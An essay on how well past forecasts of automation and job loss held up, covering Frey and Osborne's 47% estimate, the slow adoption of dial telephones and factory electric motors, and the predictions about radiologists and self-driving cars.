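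The number of Americans with jobs rose from about 99 million in 1980 to 119 million in 1990 and 137 million in 2000. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because its 20 million fewer jobs were relative to the number needed to make the goods of 2000 with the methods of 1980. Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy adapted smoothly, and unemployment that year was about 4%.

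The savings themselves are much harder to check. American output almost doubled between 1980 and 2000 while employment rose by 38%, so each unit of output took about 29% less labour. Computers caused some of that reduction and other improvements caused the rest, but nobody can measure the split because nobody can observe the same economy without computers. Robert Solow, an economist on the commission, remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

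For total employment, the model had no real advantage over a simple trend. Its forecast depended on how much demand Leontief and Duchin assumed. Employment rose from about 66 million in 1960 to 99 million in 1980. Adding the same number of jobs again gives 133 million for 2000, which is 3% too low. Repeating the same percentage growth gives 150 million, which is 9% too high. Either would have been a decent forecast of the number of jobs, though neither shows which jobs they would be.

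The model was best at predicting the mix of occupations. Leontief and Duchin expected clerical workers to fall from 17.8% of the workforce in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000. Sceptics at the time replied that office technology had brought only modest productivity gains, and that clerical workers were concentrated in industries that were growing faster than average. The share did fall, but only to about 14% by 2000. This comparison is rough because the official definition changed in the early 1980s.

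Many of these jobs disappeared later. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of word processors and typists fell by 80% between 1999 and 2018, from 271,310 to 53,130. Data entry keyers fell by 66% and file clerks by 59%. Handel attributes the fall in typists and data entry keyers to the continuing effects of personal computers and digital data capture, which spread from the early 1980s. Leontief and Duchin had correctly identified the workers and the technology, but were wrong mainly about the speed of the change.

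### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They said computers could do these jobs after an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

They began by asking what would still be difficult for computers, drawing on research in machine learning and robotics and on a workshop at Oxford. They identified three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They thought computers could already do almost any other task, given enough data. To measure the bottlenecks, they took nine variables from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates how much of each skill an occupation requires.

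Next, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1, for automatable, only if they believed that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

They then trained a classifier on the 70 labels and used it to score all 702 occupations. The classifier gives each occupation a number *f* that depends on its nine O*NET ratings, and converts it to a probability:

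P(automatable) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 means a 50% chance, and an *f* of 2 means 88%. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, which gives similar values of *f* to occupations with similar ratings without assuming a straight-line relationship between ratings and *f*. They classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk. High-risk occupations held 47% of jobs, medium-risk 19% and low-risk 33%.

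To check the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.894. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than one labelled 0, so guessing would give 0.5.

The test shows that the labels were consistent with the O*NET ratings, not that they were right. If the researchers all made the same mistake about what computers could do, the classifier would have learned it. The labels and the bottlenecks also drew on the same workshop, so some agreement between them was likely. And the classifier was tested only on the clear cases, although the researchers had felt less sure about most of the 702 occupations.

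The average ratings show which bottlenecks mattered most to the scores.

| Bottleneck | Variable | Average rating, low-risk jobs | Average rating, high-risk jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |
| Perception and manipulation | Cramped work space | 19 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 32 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 37 |
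| Social intelligence | Persuasion | 48 | 32 |

High-risk jobs required more manual dexterity than low-risk ones, even though dexterity was supposed to protect workers. Safe jobs differed from risky ones mainly in requiring more creativity and social skill. The 47% estimate therefore depended heavily on the assumption that computers would stay bad at both.

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* argues that scoring whole occupations overstates the risk, because occupations in the high-risk group often include many tasks that are hard to automate. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, later estimated the risk from the tasks that jobs involve. Raphaela Hyee reports that this put 14% of jobs at high risk across the countries studied and 10% in the United States. Scoring tasks instead of whole occupations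 cut the American estimate by almost four-fifths, before anyone had checked what happened to employment.

### What happened to the jobs at risk

The United States added 16 million jobs after 2013, according to *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. Employment of insurance underwriters, among the occupations Frey and Osborne considered most at risk, grew by 16.4% by the end of 2021. Employment of recreational therapists, the occupation they considered safest, fell by 8.9%. Across all occupations, ITIF found a correlation of 0.26 between risk scores and job losses, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation in employment growth.

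Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, studied 21 countries using the OECD's task-based measure of risk. Employment grew in every country in the decade after 2012, but by only 6% in high-risk jobs, compared with 18% in low-risk ones. Ellen Marrison, summarising the study, says automation appears to have worsened the prospects of clerical workers, skilled agricultural workers, and metal and machinery workers. Yet countries with more jobs at risk in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards, according to an OECD policy brief on the study. The risk scores helped to predict which jobs would grow slowly, but a country's average score did not predict whether it would lose jobs overall.

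Slow growth in jobs at high risk of automation could also be the continuation of an older trend. Factory and clerical work was shrinking as a share of employment long before 2013, and extending that trend would have predicted much of the same result without a classifier. Wynne and Derr ran a better test in *Will AI replace your job*, a 2025 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They measured how each occupation's growth rate changed between 2003–13 and 2013–23, and found no correlation between that change and the occupation's risk score.

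The earlier decade in the Dallas test included the 2008 recession, when construction and manufacturing lost many jobs, and the later recovery could have hidden some effect of automation. But Handel's study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics is consistent with the Dallas result. He took 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples of jobs under threat. Employment in them grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all jobs.

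Frey and Osborne had argued that the Bureau's ten-year projections lag behind technology. If so, the Bureau should have been too optimistic about high-risk occupations. But Wynne and Derr found no relationship between the risk scores and the Bureau's errors. The Bureau had projected growth of 7.8% for Handel's 27 occupations, very close to the actual growth.

The Bureau's projections for individual occupations were much worse. It expected the number of telemarketers to fall by 11% between 2008 and 2018, but the number fell by 51%. It expected the number of labourers who move freight and stock to fall by 0.8%, but the number rose by 27.5%, perhaps because of online shopping. The errors largely cancelled out when Handel added the occupations together.

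A forecast can look right because of something the forecaster did not consider. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% probability of computerisation, and the number of telemarketers fell by half. But the Bureau's researchers attributed most of the fall to "do not call" registers and caller ID, which let people avoid the calls.

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) matched Frey and Osborne's scores to 70 occupations and looked at employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the medium-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better than both. Results varied widely within the high-risk group.

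| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in jobs, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | −47% |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | −33% |
| Packaging machine operators | 0.98 | −2% |
| Restaurant hosts | 0.97 | +1% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.93 | +28% |
| Models | 0.98 | +131% |

The average gives every occupation the same weight, regardless of size. Without one small occupation, models, the fall in the high-risk group would be about 6%. The 70 occupations also came from a list of those most and least suited to AI chatbots, so they don't represent the whole economy. Like the earlier studies, this one supports a weak link between the scores and job losses, but it provides little evidence of how strong the link is.

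### Was it a forecast of job losses?

Many people read the 47% as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Coelli and Borland (2019) blamed most of the alarming headlines about robots and jobs on this study, and judged that its predictions were far from accurate after six years. Handel compared the number with actual job losses and found that only about 80 occupations lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018. These occupations had accounted for about 6% of all jobs in 1999.

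Frey and Osborne's defence is that they estimated technical feasibility and, in their words, made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They listed what they left out, including wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance, and cases where a computer takes over part of a job and frees the worker for other tasks. An occupation could be entirely automatable and still grow for years, so employment figures alone can't refute the estimate.

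The defence is fair, but it doesn't cover the whole paper. Frey and Osborne also wrote that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, and that computers were likely to replace workers in high-scoring occupations relatively soon. That is a prediction about adoption, and the evidence since 2013 counts against it. On a timeline of "a decade or two", the first decade ended in 2023 with no visible break in employment trends, and the second ends in 2033.

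To test the feasibility estimate, researchers could take a sample of the 702 occupations, list the tasks in each, have machines attempt them, and ask employers whether the results were good enough. An occupation would count as automatable only if machines could do every task, since that was the standard for the original labels. The researchers could then calculate the AUC of the 2013 scores against the new results and check calibration, meaning whether about nine in ten occupations with scores near 0.9 turned out to be automatable.

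If even one company runs a service without human workers in some occupation, such as taxis without drivers, that is also good evidence that machines can do the job, at least in that setting. Companies may keep workers because of cost, law or habit, so the presence of workers doesn't show that machines can't do the job.

The other half of the estimate, about which jobs were safe, is easier to test, and parts of it have already failed. Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to replace people in highly creative or social work in the next decade or two. They wrote that making a subtle joke would take a store of knowledge comparable to a human's. Fortune (2023) reported that they reexamined the paper after generative AI arrived to ask whether they had underestimated the near-term effects of automation. In that reappraisal, Frey (2023) explains that chatbots had made very little progress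 by 2013, and that one of the few to fool human judges did so by pretending to be a Ukrainian boy with basic language skills.

Broady and colleagues collect some of the evidence since then. In one 2024 experiment, people rated jokes by a version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as jokes by humans. In another study, several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56% for people. These are proxy measures, and doing well on them doesn't mean a model can run a negotiation. But they measure the abilities that Frey and Osborne used to separate safe jobs from risky ones. Frey and Osborne's method could not forecast when computers would overcome a bottleneck. They said they would not predict how many years it would take, and they had no data on how quickly computers were improving at creative or social tasks.

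## Telephone operators and electric motors: how long adoption took

Historians have measured how long employers took to install automatic telephone exchanges and electric factory motors once the machines worked, and both took decades. Frey and Osborne did not estimate any such delay.

### Ninety years at the switchboard

Early telephone users had to ask an operator, usually a young woman, to connect each call, which she did by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could connect calls without an operator. The story goes that the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and was diverting Strowger's calls.

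An automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. A few small telephone companies bought Strowger's equipment, especially for rural exchanges where they could not staff a switchboard all night, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, did not. Strowger offered to sell the technology to AT&T's Bell System but never got a reply, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019).

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to trace how the company adopted automatic switches. AT&T tried them in the early 1900s and found that they saved little money and gave no better service than operators. By 1917 the machines matched operators on speed and accuracy, and AT&T began recommending them for large cities. Its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. AT&T's first dial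 telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, switched over in June 1978.

Interpolating between those figures puts AT&T halfway through the changeover in about 1937, 48 years after Strowger's invention but only 20 years after AT&T's engineers judged the machines good enough for big cities. The 20-year figure is the fairer measure of the adoption lag, and it happens to match the roughly 20 years that banks took to roll out cash machines.

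Around 1940, Congress heard warnings that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" in a few years. Complete mechanisation took 38. A straight line through the 1930 and 1940 figures does little better, since it reaches 100% in 1954. An S-curve is a more sensible choice here, because the share of exchanges converted cannot pass 100%. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted this kind of curve to the spread of hybrid corn in 1957:

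share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

A logistic curve fitted to the same two figures reaches 90% in 1955 and 99% in 1976, and leaves about 0.8% of the system unconverted in 1978, when AT&T finished. Two points determine this curve exactly, so the close match may be luck. But the conversion did have a long tail, which the straight line misses entirely. Neither method would have worked in 1915, when the technology was 26 years old and AT&T had not begun to convert.

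### Why AT&T waited

AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had studied automatic switching for years. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the change, but not for long enough to explain the delay. Regulators limited the return AT&T could earn on its capital, which if anything encouraged it to buy machines. Countries with state-run telephone services took about as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia did the same in 1912 and 1991.

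Feigenbaum and Gross attribute part of the delay to how much else depended on the operator. She timed calls, wrote billing tickets, and helped callers who had the wrong number or none at all. To take her out of local calls, AT&T needed new handsets, new directories, sometimes new buildings, regulators' approval for new prices, and customers who were willing to dial. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, so AT&T printed letters on the dial to let them spell the start of the name. Dial service might not have been feasible without the letters.

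They illustrate the problem with a simple model. A company carries out several activities, such as billing and repairs. Each activity involves its own task and a task shared by all the activities, which for AT&T was switching. Automating either task cuts the activity's cost by α/2. The company also saves β whenever an activity's two tasks are both manual or both automatic.

| What the company automates | Cost per activity | Cost if α = 0.2 and β = 0.15 |
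|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.85 |
| Only the shared task | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 |
| Everything | 1 − α − β | 0.65 |

With these numbers, installing only the switch raises the company's costs, even though the switch does its own task more cheaply than an operator. This happens whenever β is larger than α/2. Automating everything cuts costs by almost a quarter, but the company has to pay to change every task. A company in this position can sensibly leave a working machine unused for years. The model shows that this explanation is coherent, but Feigenbaum and Gross did not measure α or β, so it doesn't show how much of the delay the explanation accounts for.

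The other part of their explanation is the size of the town. An exchange with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and a billion for 45,000. In big cities, manual service became slow and error-prone, and AT&T feared it would eventually have to hire most of the young women there. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, the saving from automation is roughly

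(*c* − *c*′) × *Q*²/2

where *c* and *c*′ are the costs per connection with operators and with machines. If converting an exchange costs a fixed amount *F*, it pays only when *Q* is larger than √(2*F* ÷ (*c* − *c*′)). For conversion to pay in a town a tenth of the size, it would have to become a hundred times cheaper, or save a hundred times as much per connection. That exaggerates the real gap, because operators handled actual calls rather than possible ones and a small exchange needed less equipment.

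Larger cities adopted dial service sooner. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. More than 40% of Americans lived in rural areas that year, so a forecaster who looked only at big cities would have overestimated how close the country was to finishing the switch to dial.

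### What happened to the operators

When a city of up to 100,000 people switched to dial, the number of operators there fell by nearly half. The telephone company still needed operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls, and it hired more clerks and mechanics. Total employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30%.

Nationally, the number of operators kept rising. The telephone industry had almost 190,000 in 1930. Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024) puts the number of women working as telephone-company operators in 1950 at about 350,000, with perhaps another million at switchboards in offices, hotels and factories. The figures come from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but the increase is clear. More than 60 years after Strowger's invention, with most of the Bell System on dial, there were more operators than ever, probably because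 people were making so many more calls. There are almost none now. Anyone who predicted the number of operators from the spread of dial service would have got the direction wrong for decades, as with cash machines and bank tellers.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) linked individual census records across decades in *Answering the Call of Automation*. They found that women who already worked as operators when their city switched to dial were less likely than operators elsewhere to be working at all ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

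Younger women did better than people feared at the time. Automation may have closed off entry-level jobs for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the most affected age groups, yet their employment rate did not fall. They found other jobs that paid about as well, including as typists and secretaries. A forecast that young women's employment would continue on trend would have been right about the total but would not have helped operators who were about to lose their jobs.

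### Factories built around a steam engine

Power stations were running in London and New York by 1881, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until the 1920s. The economist Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which is quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* from Faster, Please!

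A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Machines stood where the shafts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work.

The simplest way to electrify a factory was to replace the steam engine with one large motor and keep the shafts that drove the machines. This saved some energy but left the layout unchanged. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates this change to between 1880 and 1930. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single floor and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and it rarely paid to abandon a steam-powered factory that still worked. Electrification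 was therefore delayed until old factories wore out or growing industries built new ones.

Productivity data show the same delay. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that American manufacturing output relative to inputs of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Compounded, that is growth of at most 35% over the three decades and at least 63% over the next one. Other things also changed in the 1920s, so electric motors can't explain all of the faster growth.

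A forecaster in 1919 who extended the previous thirty years of slow productivity growth would have predicted a gain of about 10% by 1929. The actual gain was six times as large, because factory owners were only starting to exploit a technology that had existed for decades. Herbert Simon expected change too early, but extending a productivity trend can just as easily lead a forecaster to expect it too late.

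### Average lags, and how they have shortened

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, based on 15 technologies in 166 countries. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred the adoption date from the shape of each country's usage curve. Usage climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. American steam and motor shipping was already on the flatter part of its curve when the data began, so they estimated that the United States adopted it in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent.

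Adoption times varied widely. The 2008 version of the paper put the average at 47 years, the median at 35 and the standard deviation at 39. The United States and Britain adopted new technologies much faster than other countries.

Their lag also differs from the one that matters for automation, which runs from when a machine is good enough to use until it is widely used. Starting at invention usually overstates this delay, and ending when a country first adopts the technology understates it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

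Newer technologies have spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later than another had an adoption lag 4.3 years shorter on average, and that this pattern held equally before and after 1950. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization.

| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Average lag in years |
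|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Invention, 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | First car, 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | First silicon cell, 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | First microprocessor-based computer, 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | Launch of its basic protocol, 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 |

The personal computer's adoption lag was 14 years. If lags keep shrinking by 4.3 years per decade, as in Comin and Hobijn's trend, they reach zero for technologies invented in about 2006. A technology invented in 2022 would be in use seven years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot go on forever. Fink and colleagues instead assume that lags shrink by a constant percentage, so they never fall below zero. In advanced economies the rate is 0.68% for each later year of invention, which halves lags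 about once a century.

The table probably exaggerates how much faster digital technologies spread. It starts counting for 4G when a company was already selling the service, but for electric cars it starts at a prototype. The 4G figures also include everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The internet's six years is better evidence for fast adoption, although the internet could use telephone lines and computers that people already had. Solar power had the longest lag in the table despite decades of falling costs.

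### One feasibility date, three lags

Suppose AI becomes able to do a certain office job acceptably in 2030. The table shows when employers would be using it widely for that job under three different lags, and how old a worker aged 25 in 2030 would be by then.

| Lag | Similar to | Widespread use | Worker's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Internet | 2035 | 30 |
| 15 years | Personal computer | 2045 | 40 |
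| 45 years | Comin and Hobijn's average | 2075 | 70 |

With the shortest lag, the worker has to find a new career almost immediately, while with the longest she could retire from the job. Changing the lag from 5 years to 45 moves the adoption date by 40 years, whereas the choice of doubling time moved the earlier forecast for year-long tasks by only about two years. A more accurate trend for AI ability therefore does little to improve a forecast of the adoption date unless the forecaster also has a good estimate of the lag.

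Automation would affect some workers long before its use became widespread. The dial system reached telephone operators in Norfolk almost sixty years before it reached those on Santa Catalina Island. Even with a 45-year lag, the first job losses could come within a few years of 2030, in the workplaces where automation is most profitable.

### Does AI need a new factory?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI affects society more than AI's abilities will. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with people, including many heads of AI companies, who expect superintelligence to overcome these obstacles.

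Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs would still have to go through years of clinical trials. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, instant discovery would only cut the total from twelve years to eight. They want people to work on the remaining delay, for example by finding out what stops researchers from testing more drugs in computer simulations. If they are right, the lag depends partly on what regulators and companies choose to do, which makes it harder to forecast from past averages.

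AI could be adopted faster than these technologies because it is software. Companies can run it on computers they already own, so they don't have to wait for a factory to wear out. AI can also do some of its own installation, such as writing the code that connects it to a company's records. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, this would make it cheaper to automate all the connected tasks together, which AT&T found hard.

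The telephone exchange also suggests a better version of this reply. Strowger's switch left part of the operator's job to the caller, so AT&T had to supply new telephones and teach people to dial. A machine that could listen to the caller and plug in the right wire would have needed far fewer changes. An AI system that reads the same emails and uses the same programs as an employee is closer to that machine. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that technologies that fit into existing routines, such as hybrid corn and antibiotics, have spread quickly. AI for detecting financial fraud has also spread relatively quickly, while AI for drug discovery has spread more slowly.

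But many of AT&T's obstacles had little to do with equipment. Managers doubted that the machines would save money, regulators had to approve new prices, and some customers resented doing the dialling themselves. Better software doesn't remove obstacles like these. A company that installs an AI system in an afternoon might still need a year to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. ChatGPT's rapid spread shows how quickly people will try a new tool, which is a much smaller step than handing a job over to it.

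The reply is therefore strongest for work that has few connections to other tasks and where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, such as translating a company's internal documents. A lag shorter than the personal computer's seems plausible there. The reply is much weaker where the law or the customer requires a person. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical areas to trail invention by decades. Most jobs include both kinds of work, so a single lag for AI as a whole would be wrong for many of them.

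## Radiologists and drivers: predictions with dates

Around 2015, well-known people in AI and the car industry predicted when machines would take over radiology and driving. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, expected software to outdo radiologists by about 2021. Several people building self-driving cars expected them to be common by about 2020. Both occupations still exist, though machines now do part of the work in each, and there are good enough records to see where the forecasts went wrong.

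### What Hinton predicted

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better within five years. In the longer quotation in The New Republic, he said it might take ten. He had reason to be confident about images, because the winning program's error rate in ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, fell from 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015.

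The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, divides the remark into two parts. Hinton predicted that AI would do the diagnostic reading of scans, which was within his expertise. He also advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, and whether that was good advice depended on regulation, costs and what the job involves.

Radiology residency takes five or six years, so if American hospitals had followed the advice and stopped taking trainees in 2017, they would have lost about five graduating classes by 2026. At roughly 1,200 people a class, that is 6,000 radiologists, or nearly one in six.

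### Good test scores, weaker results in hospitals

Software beat radiologists on some tests well before Hinton's deadline. In 2017 a free program called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, as Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Companies have since released programs that outperform radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases.

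These programs were less useful in hospitals than their scores suggested. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Equipment differs between hospitals, and training sets leave out blurred images and doubtful diagnoses. One radiologist described a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Most programs also answer only one question, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib, so covering even part of a radiologist's day would take dozens.

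The same thing had already happened with mammograms. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that flags suspicious areas, after trials in which radiologists did better with such software than without it. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using the software found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without it found 68%. Many of the specialists using the software seemed to treat a film with no flags as clear.

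Until 2018, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid doctors an extra $7 per mammogram to use the software, which probably helps to explain why they adopted it so quickly. A forecaster looking at the adoption curve in 2010 would have thought the software was close to taking over, although it wasn't helping.

Approval counts for newer software are similarly misleading. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) counts 25 AI radiology products on the US market in 2016. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts 1,230 in September 2026. The number therefore doubled about every 21 months, as fast as many measures of computing progress. But 1,553 of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's full list, which covers all of medicine, got there by a route that only requires the maker to show that a device is equivalent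 to one already on sale. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers found registered trials for only 0.3% of the radiology tools. The number of approvals shows how many products companies have brought to market, but it is weak evidence of how much of the work those products can do.

The approved products also lag behind the best AI. According to Mesko, none of them used generative AI as of September 2026. In November, the FDA granted a "breakthrough" designation to Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but isn't an approval.

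### Why there are more radiologists than in 2016

In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton said he had based his idea of the job on a former student, who didn't much like people and so took a job in which he only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images.

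If software took over all of that reading and nothing else changed, the remaining work would take 64% as long per case, so each radiologist could handle 1 ÷ 0.64, or 1.56, times as many cases. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists unless the number of scans grew by 56%. The use of imaging per insured patient in the United States grew by about that much, 60%, between 2000 and 2008. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital got through 98% more CT scans within a year, and nobody there lost their job.

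The result depends heavily on the share of time spent reading scans. A radiologist who works from home and spends 90% of the day on scans could handle ten times as many cases if AI did the reading, but demand is unlikely to grow tenfold. Hinton's forecast was much more reasonable for people like his student than for radiologists in general.

| Measure, United States | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
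| AI radiology products on the market | 25 (2016) | 1,230 (2026) |
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| Training places | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) |

The workforce figures come from a Yale study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Other counts show similar growth. The American College of Radiology reports that the number of radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. An economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* puts the rise over the past ten years at about 10%.

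A very simple trend forecast would have done well for radiologists. Someone who knew nothing about AI and assumed in 2010 that the number of radiologists per person would stay the same would have underestimated the 2022 number by 3.5%.

Employers want more radiologists than they can find. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 radiology jobs advertised in May 2026, about one for every five radiologists in the country, and 1,470 of the adverts had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa's slightly older figure of $520,000 was 48% above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so the real gain was closer to a tenth. Ageing patients and wider insurance cover also increased demand, so these figures don't show that AI created jobs for radiologists.

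The shortage of radiologists may last. The American College of Radiology expects the workforce to be 20.9% larger in 2055 if radiologists keep leaving at the rate they have since the pandemic and the number of training places doesn't change. It expects the number of scans to grow by 17% to 25%, depending on the type. The workforce projection assumes that radiologists will enter and leave the profession at current rates for thirty years, so it doesn't account for any change in what hospitals need them for.

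### Could hospitals replace radiologists now?

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that AI isn't ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale.

The rules would stop Katz from trying it on most patients. Medicare and Medicaid, two US public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes on its own. The FDA sets a higher bar for software that works without a doctor, which has to recognise and reject scans it can't handle. One of the few programs to meet that standard checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed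 with that damage, and its maker covers the clinic's liability if the program gets a case wrong.

If Katz is right, these rules are now the main thing keeping Hinton's forecast from coming true. The evidence for Katz's view is thin, though, because few of the products have been through a trial. About half of American radiologists use AI in some form, and it doesn't always save them time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check every finding.

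Hinton has changed the date but kept the prediction. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he said his timeline was off by about a factor of three, which would move the date from 2021 to about 2031. In the June 2026 interview he called the original "a bad prediction" and said he hadn't allowed for people wanting more scans once reading them got cheaper. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones.

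If AI takes over reading scans in 2031, Hinton's five-year forecast will have been ten years too early. That error would be twice the lead time, which is several times the typical error for cost trends relative to their lead time. The trend he relied on did continue, but his main mistake was to treat accuracy at labelling images as a proxy for the whole job. Even if radiologists had only read scans, rules that slowed adoption and software that was less reliable outside the test set would have delayed the change.

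### Self-driving cars by 2020

The forecasts for self-driving cars came mostly from people who were building them, and who had investors and customers to impress.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His team aimed to make sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years | By late 2019 the project, renamed Waymo, ran a small taxi service near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
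| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver in 2017 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Ford, 2016 | A mass-produced taxi with no steering wheel by 2021 | Ford never launched it, and the self-driving venture it had backed closed in 2022 |

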